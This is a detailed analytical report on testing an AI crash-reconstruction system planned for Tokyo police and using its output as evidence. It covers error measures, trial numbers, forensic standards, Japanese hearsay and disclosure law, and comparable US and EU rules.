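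If the reconstruction and the inspection disagree, either could be wrong, since the inspection may depend on a driver's memory. Investigators need a third source, such as an event data recorder, before they can count a case as a test of accuracy. Cases without one can still show how often suitable footage exists, how often the map is out of date and how many hours the work takes. They won't show directly how much sooner a road could reopen, because officers will still be measuring the road by hand.

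The results for night, rain, distant cameras, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians should appear separately. Some combinations matter more than any one condition, because a system may track pedestrians well by day and cars well at night but lose a pedestrian in dark clothes on a wet road. Tests that start in June will include Tokyo's rainy season, but the longest nights come in December, just before the planned launch. Staged night drives in the summer would leave more time to correct any problems.

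### What to measure

No single number is enough to judge the system. The truck tests by Iuliani and colleagues illustrate five useful measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Their result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Average size of the errors, ignoring direction | 1.25 mph (2.0 km/h) |
| Bias | Average error when high and low results cancel out | 0.96 mph (1.5 km/h) too low |
| Largest error | The worst single result | 5 mph (8 km/h) too low |
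| Coverage | How often the true speed was within the stated error range | 255 of 269 videos (94.8%) |
| Declined | Videos the team judged unsuitable | 53 of 322 (16%) |

Bias matters because taking more measurements does not reduce it. If a system's speed estimates are usually 3 km/h too high, averaging its results from ten cameras will still make drivers look faster than they were.

A low average error can hide the large errors, which matter most. Suppose a system is wrong by 1 km/h in 95 of 100 drives and by 30 km/h in the other five, when the tracker followed the wrong car. Its average error is only 2.45 km/h. A system that was always wrong by 3 km/h would have a worse average but be much safer to use. Cui's claimed accuracy would be easier to assess if the abstract also gave the largest error.

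An overall coverage figure can also hide poor results from one camera. In Iuliani and colleagues' test, the error range included the true speed in 94.8 per cent of videos, very close to the intended 95 per cent. But 12 of the 14 misses came from one high-resolution camera that recorded only seven images per second. Its error range included the true speed in 30 of 42 videos, or 71 per cent, compared with 225 of 227 for all the other cameras. An investigator who relied on the overall figure when using footage from that camera would be badly misled.

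A system can also achieve perfect coverage by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so testers need to report their width too. When the truck drove across the camera's view, the average margin was 3.2 mph either way and coverage was 89 per cent. When it drove towards or away from the camera, the average margin was 8.3 mph and coverage was 98 per cent. The average error was nearly the same in both cases, which suggests that the margins were too narrow in the first and wider than necessary in the second.

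The police need to include test footage from which speed cannot be determined, to check that the system declines to give one. For example, the wheels might be hidden throughout, or the only two usable images might be too close together. The police should count how often the system gives a speed anyway, and how often it declines when a careful analyst could have worked one out. A system that declines nearly all night footage may have a very low error rate and still be useless for the crashes in which Tokyo most needs it.

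### How many trials it takes

Before the tests start, the police should define what counts as a serious error. It might be a speed estimate that is off by more than 10 km/h, a vehicle placed on the wrong side of the centre line, or a track that switches to another car. If they wait until they see the results, they may be tempted to dismiss a bad one.

Even a perfect test leaves room for some errors:

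*chance of seeing no serious error = (1 − true error rate)^(number of trials)*

If the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance of 60 clean trials in a row is 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6 per cent. Sixty clean trials therefore rule out a rate much above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but they do not rule out 4 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at that confidence level. The table compares some results with Tokyo's caseload in 2025.

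| Trials with no serious error | Error rate that could remain (95% confidence) | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | Seven months of pedestrian deaths |
| 60 | 4.9% | Five months of fatal accidents |
| 78 | 3.8% | Seven months of fatal accidents |
| 300 | 1.0% | Twenty-seven months of fatal accidents |

Even if every fatal crash has good footage, the police will not have enough of them by January 2028 to show that the system makes serious errors in fewer than 1 per cent of fatal cases. They could also test it on accidents with serious injury, of which there are about 1,200 in seven months, and on staged drives. At 20 drives a day, 300 would take 15 days. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent for pedestrians at night would take about 300 trials of that kind without a serious error.

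With one serious error in 60 trials, the true error rate could be as high as 7.7 per cent. That error would also raise the number of trials needed to rule out a rate above 1 per cent from about 300 to 473.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Iuliani and colleagues analysed 269 videos, but these showed only 14 passes of one truck, filmed by six cameras and saved in different formats. Had there been no serious errors, 269 independent videos would have ruled out an error rate above about 1.1 per cent, while 14 independent trials would have ruled out only a rate above 19 per cent. The actual limit for such a test is somewhere between these figures, depending on whether errors come from the drive, the camera or the file format. Tokyo would learn more from 300 drives past 100 cameras than from 300 drives past one camera.

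### What British forensic standards require

England and Wales have unusually detailed rules for this work. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025) is a statutory code whose current version took effect in October 2025. It covers specialist video analysis, which includes calculating a vehicle's speed from footage, but not collision investigation in general.

The code requires the organisation to validate its method, including how it calculates the error range. The validation should also cover the software's calculations unless somebody checks them by hand. An organisation that adopts a method validated by another must still test it on its own system, for example by running the whole process on footage for which the correct result is known. Tokyo's police should likewise not rely on a supplier's test results alone.

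Under the code, analysts who use software to detect or track objects must assess how often it misses things or raises false alarms on the task in question, and tell whoever commissioned the work. Poor video can change both rates, according to the code. A supplier's figures from clear daytime footage would not meet this requirement for a blurred night recording.

The code also lists a dozen sources of error in a speed estimate, including frame timing, compression and the rolling shutter. Reports must give the error range and make clear that the speed is an estimate, not a factual finding. The Regulator warned in a 2024 notification that a missing or very narrow range may mean nobody worked out the uncertainty for that case.

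In August 2024 no organisation complied with the British code's requirements for speed estimation, which include accreditation to the international laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025, though some continued to give evidence. The code has no force in Japan, but Tokyo's police could use it as a checklist. The British experience suggests that they should not expect to meet every item in seven months.

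### Whether reviewers would catch the errors

The police will presumably have an officer approve each reconstruction. This is a limited safeguard because people tend to accept automated results that look reasonable, especially after many correct ones. The studies of police reports drafted by AI do not show how many errors reviewers missed, and a wrong track on a map may be harder to notice than a wrong sentence.

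The trial should therefore test the officers who review the reconstructions as well as the software. Testers could take correct reconstructions and insert errors, such as a swapped vehicle, a shifted clock or a stop line from an old map, then mix the altered reconstructions with unaltered ones. If officers catch 30 of 40 inserted errors, the true share they would catch is probably between 60 and 86 per cent.

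Even a fairly good reviewer misses some errors. Suppose the system makes a serious error in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers catch three quarters of these. One case in 200 would still go through with a serious error. In Tokyo, that would be less than one case a year if the police used the system only for fatal accidents, and about 11 a year if they also used it for every accident with serious injury.

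The error range does not cover gross mistakes. The Forensic Science Regulator explains that measurement uncertainty covers the imperfections of a measurement, while gross human errors need a second person's check. A tracker that follows the wrong car needs the same check, because it may still measure that car's speed to within 2 km/h.

To have a real chance of catching an error, a reviewer needs to form a view before seeing the system's answer. The Forensic Science Regulator's code requires a blind check when it is the only substantive control on an important finding, or when the finding rests on an analyst's experience instead of objective data. It also requires analysts who compare images to note the distinguishing features of an unknown object before they see the known one. For a crash, an officer could describe the car in the footage before looking at photographs of the suspect's car.

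The reviewer could also mark the wheels in two images and calculate a rough speed by hand. If this gives 60 km/h and the system reports 85 km/h, something is wrong, even if the hand calculation is only accurate to within 10 km/h. For important speeds, the reviewer should rerun the system with some of the images left out. When Kokalarov and colleagues reanalysed their collision, removing early images of the car changed its calculated initial speed by up to 3.0 km/h, although an earlier version of the analysis had put the effect below 0.4 km/h. A result that depends heavily on a few images should be reported with a wider error range or not at all.

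Careful review takes time. If the department counts the minutes saved but not the errors reviewers catch, reviewers will have a strong incentive to approve results quickly. They also need the authority to reject a reconstruction without having to produce a better one.

### Testing again after every update

A software update can make earlier test results out of date. If the police find a serious error in October 2027 and the supplier retrains the tracker to fix it, the successful trials from the summer will have tested a different version of the program. The police can use the footage in which they found the error to check the fix, but they can't use it for another blind test. They should therefore keep some recordings that neither the supplier nor the operators have seen.

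Each new version should first run on the same old recordings as the previous one, with the results broken down in the same way. An overall improvement is not enough, because the average error can fall while errors for one type of vehicle rise. If one recording in twenty shows a bicycle, and errors for bicycles double from 3 to 6 km/h while those for cars, trucks and motorcycles fall from 2 to 1.7 km/h, the average still falls. Any change to the network that detects or tracks vehicles should also lead to a new blind test, but cosmetic changes to the interface need not.

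Changes outside the neural network can also affect the results. In their revised analysis, Kokalarov and colleagues used the same vehicle coordinates as an earlier forensic report. The motorcycle's speed changed by less than 0.2 km/h. But they replaced the car's initial speed of 45.2 km/h with an average of 47.9 km/h over the early images, because they no longer accepted the assumption that the car had first moved at a steady speed. If the police keep a copy of every version of the system, they can rerun old cases when a later test reveals a fault.

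Cameras and recorders also receive updates, which can change the frame rate or compression. Filming a calibrated timer after each update would reveal a change in timing, but it would not prove how the recorder was working at the time of an earlier crash. The British code requires analysts who rely on such test recordings to state their assumption that the recorder was working in the same way at the time of the crash.

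## Using a reconstruction as evidence in court

An error in a reconstruction helps a defendant only if somebody finds it and can raise it in court. Japan has no special evidence rules for AI, so judges would have to apply a code from 1948, when evidence meant paper documents and live witnesses, to the Tokyo system's output. A reconstruction often combines police records of the road, which are fairly easy to use under that code, with records of what people remember, which are much harder to use.

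### How an inspection report becomes evidence

Article 320 of the Code of Criminal Procedure bars hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. Hearsay includes a written account offered in place of the writer's testimony. An inspection report is such an account, so prosecutors need an exception to use it.

The simplest exception is consent, under Article 326. Most defendants in Japan admit the charge, and their lawyers usually agree to the police reports. The Supreme Court (1971) dismissed a complaint about an inspection report because the defendant and his lawyer had agreed to it and so had given up the right to question its author. A lawyer who agrees to a diagram drawn from a 3D map would presumably lose the same right, even if nobody had explained how the police made the map.

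If the defence does not consent to the report, prosecutors can use Article 321(3), which requires the officer who wrote it to testify that it was truly made. Niwa explains that this testimony covers the accuracy of the findings as well as the authorship. The article was written for inspections under a warrant. In September 1960, the Supreme Court (最高裁判所) extended it to on-site inspections, which need no warrant, and held that this did not violate the constitutional right to examine witnesses. The usual justification for admitting these reports is that trained officers write them and that written measurements are more exact than memory.

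The next problem was how to treat what drivers and witnesses say while they point things out. The Supreme Court (1961) decided that asking people to point is only a means of carrying out the inspection, not of questioning them. They need not sign the report, and prosecutors need not call them as witnesses. The Supreme Court (1966) confirmed this.

Suppose a driver stands in the road and says, "I first saw her from here," and an officer measures 22 metres from there to the crossing. The report can prove the distance but cannot, on its own, prove that the driver first saw her from that spot. The 1961 decision depended on this distinction, since the trial court had cited the report as a whole but had not relied on the explanations in it as statements. The court had also heard from one of the people who gave those explanations, and the defence had been able to cross-examine that person.

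### When a re-enactment counts as a statement

Police sometimes ask people to act out what happened. The Supreme Court set limits on this in 2005, in a case about groping on a train. The victim had re-enacted the assault on a bench in a police station corridor, with a policewoman playing the attacker. The defendant had done the same on two folding chairs in an interview room. Officers photographed both re-enactments and wrote captions recording what each person said. The defence objected, but after the officer who made the two reports testified, the trial court admitted everything under Article 321(3).

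The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. The police had staged the scenes mainly to clarify what the two people were saying, but the prosecution was really using them to prove that the crime had happened that way. The captions and photographs therefore also had to meet the stricter rules for statements. The court excluded the captions because neither person had signed them. The photographs needed no signature because a camera records mechanically. The court accepted the photographs of the defendant because he had posed voluntarily, but excluded those of the victim because they did not meet the other conditions. It upheld the conviction on the remaining evidence.

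Trial courts kept making the mistake. The Supreme Court (2015) found that a court had acted unlawfully when it relied on Article 321(3) alone to admit a report of re-enactments by a victim and an eyewitness. Again, the error did not change the result.

An animated crash built from a driver's account is more like the re-enactment with chairs in the interview room than a measurement of the road. It may be even weaker evidence than the re-enactment, because the software's operator has to place the figures and choose how they move. A court is therefore unlikely to treat the animation as a mechanical recording of what the driver showed.

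Prosecutors can sometimes show a witness pictures that have not been admitted as evidence. In 2011, the Supreme Court approved the showing of re-enactment photographs to a victim on the witness stand, after the defence had refused to let them in as evidence, because she had already described the assault in detail and the photographs only made her testimony clearer. Prosecutors could probably show a witness a simulated view in the same way, provided the witness first describes the crash without it.

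### Niwa's analysis of 3D maps

Niwa applied these rules to 3D maps in his slides of May 2023, and he treats three uses differently.

One proposal is to keep the map under Article 321(3) if the police use it only as the scene diagram in an inspection report, but to also require proof of how they made it. The police could set out the technical requirements separately or attach a specification.

Courts accept a hand-drawn diagram on the word of the officer who drew it, and that officer measured the road in person and can answer questions about it. An officer who opens a map that a contractor made eight months earlier can testify only to what the software displayed. A few check measurements at the scene would solve much of this problem with little extra work, because the officer could then vouch for the map from personal observation.

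Niwa is much more doubtful about records of a witness pointing out positions in a virtual scene. He thinks such a record is hardly admissible at present unless the police prove that the map reproduces the real place exactly or that, for some other reason, pointing on the screen was no different from pointing on the road. At the least, he says, the witness's explanations can't be part of the inspection report and must meet the rules for statements.

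Requiring a reconstruction to match the scene exactly seems too strict, because real scenes change as well. A witness who returns four weeks after a crash may find different light and traffic, and no parked van. But Niwa's conclusion may still hold even if the map is perfect. In the 1961 decision, pointing was acceptable because it showed officers what to inspect. On a screen, officers inspect only the model, so any distances they record are measurements of the model.

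The stricter rules are not much of an obstacle to using the driver's statement. Police can attach a screenshot to a written statement and have the driver sign it, and under Article 322 a voluntary admission is then admissible. Anyone else's statement to the police is admissible over an objection only if the person cannot testify (because of death, illness or absence abroad, for example), the statement is indispensable, and it was made in especially reliable circumstances. The rules are somewhat looser for statements to a prosecutor. In practice, most witnesses would have to come to court and point at the screen there, which is arguably fairer.

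Pointing is a large part of an on-site inspection, so if courts agree with Niwa, the Tokyo police will still want to take drivers and witnesses to the road in disputed cases. The system will then save less closure time than the measurements alone suggest.

When investigators lay footage over the map or recreate the movement of vehicles and people, Niwa would treat the result as an expert report under Article 321(4), because making it takes special skill and knowledge. He still wants judges to scrutinise the calibration and alignment before giving the result any weight.

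Article 321(4) is formally no stricter than 321(3), since both require the author to testify that the document was truly made. In practice, they differ in who can be the author. An analyst who checked each box against the footage could explain why the tracker chose one car over another, while an officer who pressed a button could only describe pressing it.

The distinction between a police report and an expert report is unclear. In an early case about rubber-shoe prints, the Supreme Court accepted a police diagram that combined officers' observations with their inferences from them, and held that this was more than mere opinion. An officer who counts frames and divides distance by time might be doing something similar. The case offers only weak support, though, because the defence had consented and a neural network's output is very different from an officer's inference about a footprint.

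The report writer's employer also matters. 関口 (2016), in *刑事判例研究*, discusses a Tokyo High Court judgment that admitted customs officers' reports in a drug smuggling case under Article 321(3). But in 2008 the Supreme Court refused to extend that article to a private fire investigator's report on a burning test, and instead admitted the report as equivalent to an expert report. Courts would probably treat a report by an engineer from the company that supplies Tokyo's system the same way.

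### The outputs announced in Tokyo

There appears to be no published Japanese judgment on a crash reconstruction made with AI or from a 3D map, and no public guidance from the National Police Agency or the Ministry of Justice on using one as evidence. The table is therefore a prediction based on Niwa's reasoning and the Supreme Court's decisions. It covers the outputs that Tuoi Tre News lists and assumes that the defence does not consent.

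| Output | Likely route into evidence | Who would have to testify |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fixed objects | Inspection report, with proof of how the map was made | The reporting officer, perhaps also the surveyor |
| Vehicle's speed | Expert report | The analyst |
| Relative positions from footage | Expert report | The analyst |
| Relative positions from memory | Statement | The witness, unless it is the driver's signed admission |
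| View from above | Expert report, plus the rules for statements where it depends on memory | The analyst and any such witness |
| Driver's or pedestrian's view | The same | The same |
| Scene diagram | Inspection report for the road; the routes above for anything added to it | The reporting officer and whoever supplied the additions |

Distances between kerbs, poles and painted lines should cause the fewest disputes in court, because anyone can measure them at the site unless the road has changed.

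Speeds will probably cause the most argument, because nobody can measure them after the accident. The code does not require an error range, so a court could admit a speed without one, and it would be up to the defence to ask for it.

Positions on the map are difficult to assess because each dot may come from a measurement or a statement. If a camera recorded the car but only the driver remembers where the pedestrian stood, the distance between them depends partly on the driver's statement. The police should draw the two dots differently and say in the report where each came from. Otherwise the court may have to reject the whole picture or, more likely, will admit it without noticing that it relies partly on a statement.

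The view from above combines many such dots and adds movement between them. The driver's and pedestrian's views also depend on assumptions, which an expert may make but should be ready to defend in court. If generative AI supplied a detail, such as the turn of a head, nobody can testify to it, and the prosecution should remove it rather than look for an exception that covers it.

The scene diagram carries a less obvious risk because the software can draw a position calculated from footage alongside a measured lane width. An officer's testimony that the diagram was truly made might then appear to verify both.

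Once a reconstruction is admitted, judges decide how much weight to give it, but Japanese courts do not have a good record of catching weak science at this stage. In 2000, the Supreme Court upheld the use of an early DNA test in the Ashikaga murder case, reasoning that its theory was sound and that skilled people had carried it out by a scientifically trusted method. New tests in 2009 showed that the DNA was not the defendant's, and a court acquitted Toshikazu Sugaya in 2010, after more than 17 years in custody. The new tests were possible only because the victim's shirt still existed, and rechecking a reconstruction would likewise require the original footage.

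### What the defence needs

Niwa warns that 3D evidence is easy to understand and remember and may well decide the facts, so the other side must examine how it was made. Experiments with animations give the same reason for care. To do this, a defence expert needs at least:

- the original video files, including footage from cameras that the police decided not to use
- the date of the map, how it was made, and the check measurements
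- the point pairs used to calibrate each camera, and the remaining mismatch
- the software version, its settings and any random starting number
- the boxes, contact points and image times behind each speed
- the test results for similar cameras, light and road users
- every run that the analyst rejected, with the reason

Rejected runs may be the most valuable item to disclose. Suppose an analyst assumes that a camera recorded 15 images per second and calculates a speed of 63 km/h on a road with a 60 km/h limit. An earlier run, which assumed 14.1 images per second, gave 59 km/h. The analyst may have had a good reason to prefer the higher frame rate, but if the court sees only the finished report, nobody will know to ask what it was.

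The defence also needs time and a way to open the files. A video of the screen would not let an expert change one setting and see how the reconstruction changes.

### What Japanese disclosure rules provide

Prosecutors must show the defence any evidence they intend to use. In an ordinary trial, the code guarantees the defence little else, although prosecutors often hand over more when asked. The defence could therefore receive a finished reconstruction without any of the material used to produce it.

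The defence has much stronger rights if the court holds a pretrial arrangement proceeding, in which the parties settle the issues and evidence in advance. This is compulsory in lay judge trials. In a negligent driving case, the defence can ask for one, but the court decides. The defence can then obtain a list of the evidence prosecutors hold. Under Article 316-15, it can also request certain types of evidence, including physical objects, inspection reports and expert reports, if they are important for testing a particular piece of the prosecution's case. Once it has stated its own arguments, it can request evidence related to them. If prosecutors refuse, the court can order disclosure.

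In 2007, the Supreme Court held that disclosure can include material prosecutors do not hold themselves, if investigators made or obtained it in the case, a public official still keeps it as part of the job, and prosecutors can easily get it. This is crucial for a police computer system, which may store data that prosecutors have never seen. The decision was about an officer's notes, but the reasoning fits saved settings, tracking data and rejected runs on a police server quite well.

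Rules on disclosing evidence to the defence are poorly suited to the supplier's source code and training data, because a private company holds this material and did not create it for the case. The Tokyo police could address this in the contract by requiring the supplier to let defence experts test the program under a confidentiality agreement. That is easier to arrange before the purchase than during a trial.

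Disclosure also doesn't help if the software overwrites each run with the next, because the rejected alternatives are then lost even if nobody meant to hide them. The list of evidence may not help either, since it might show nine versions as a single entry for "reconstruction data".

Defendants may need footage that the police never collected, such as video from a shop across the street. Article 179 lets a suspect or defendant ask a judge to preserve evidence before the first trial hearing, but many recorders will have erased the video before a lawyer takes the case. Officers should therefore collect footage from every camera that might have recorded the crash, including footage that seems to support the driver.

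### Electronic case files

A law passed in May 2025 moves Japanese criminal procedure from paper to electronic files, and most of it is due to take effect by the end of March 2027, shortly before the Tokyo tests. It will let investigators write reports as electronic documents and prosecutors hand over evidence electronically. The case file could then include a point cloud, which can't be usefully printed.

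The law also lets investigators with a judge's warrant order companies to supply electronic data, which should help with recordings that camera operators and car makers store online. It gives the defence no equivalent power. It also sets no test of reliability for AI, so an electronic inspection report will need consent or its author's testimony, as a paper one does. How much the change helps defendants will depend on practical details, especially whether they receive the original files or a converted copy with different image times.

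### Civil claims and insurance

Once a criminal case is over, prosecutors generally let the people involved in a crash copy the police inspection report, often even when the prosecutors decided not to bring charges. Lawyers and insurers then use the report to negotiate compensation.

Japanese civil courts have no general hearsay rule, so a court could decide a claim based on a reconstruction without anyone questioning its author. Niwa's warning about checking how a reconstruction was made also applies to civil cases.

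Small errors in a speed estimate can be expensive, because compensation depends on each side's percentage of fault. The tables that Japanese judges and insurers use typically add 10 percentage points to a driver's share for exceeding the limit by 15 km/h or more. Suppose a reconstruction estimates a car's speed at 66 km/h, give or take 3, on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and the victim's losses are 60 million yen. The driver would owe 6 million yen more at 66 km/h than at 64, although both speeds are within the margin of error. An insurer who isn't told that margin has no reason to negotiate over the estimate.

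A family suing a driver may also have less chance than a defendant to see the underlying data. If the police attached the error range, the map date and the software version to the inspection report, anyone who received the report would have that information too.

### The proposed American rule

American federal courts test expert evidence for reliability under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. That rule doesn't cover AI output presented without an expert, for instance by a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such output.

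After public comments, an advisory committee of judges and lawyers revised the draft in May 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the new text, under which anyone offering AI output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

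The draft's explanatory note is more useful for Tokyo than the rule. Under the note, judges should consider whether the process has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain the process, the court should usually exclude the result unless validation studies compensate for the lack of explanation. The judge in *State v. Puloka* had similar concerns about AI-enhanced video.

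Rule 702 would apply to a Tokyo speed estimate if an analyst presented it, and Rule 707 would apply if an untrained officer did. Niwa reaches a similar conclusion by calling the result an expert report, but Japanese law has no written list of questions for the judge to ask.

The committee is also holding a separate draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under it, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated a video would first have to produce some evidence of this, and the other side would then have to show that the video is more likely than not authentic. Furman reports that only fifteen judges who answered a survey had dealt with the issue. A similar rule might suit dashcam footage that a driver supplies, since the police would not have to prove every clip genuine.

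None of this is in force. The committee decided against another round of comments on the revised Rule 707, and in June its parent committee sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether either draft is needed. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even a revived rule would likely take years, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

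Critics of the rule told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates AI systems rather than what courts may admit as evidence. Its AI Act (reproduced by SpringLex, 2024) classes AI that police use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must document them, keep logs, test their accuracy and allow for human oversight, and most of these duties would help a defence expert.

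A system like Tokyo's would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* lists examples of what is in and out of scope. AI that reconstructs crime scenes from photographs and measurements is out of scope because it helps investigators understand a scene without assessing whether the evidence is reliable. AI that enhances images is out of scope for the same reason, and so is AI that checks for speeding. The examples in scope include AI that checks whether someone has altered a video.

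The distinction is hard to defend for a crash. Software that calculates a speed from a video can mislead a court about whether the driver committed a crime, just as software that detects tampering can mislead it about whether the video is genuine. The distinction may also fail in practice. If footage from two cameras puts a car in different places and the software selects which to use, it is evaluating the reliability of evidence in the ordinary sense of the words. A supplier could avoid the question by making the software show both positions and letting an analyst choose, which would be better practice anyway.

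The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date for police systems as 2 December 2027. That is about a month before the Tokyo police expect their system to be fully operational.
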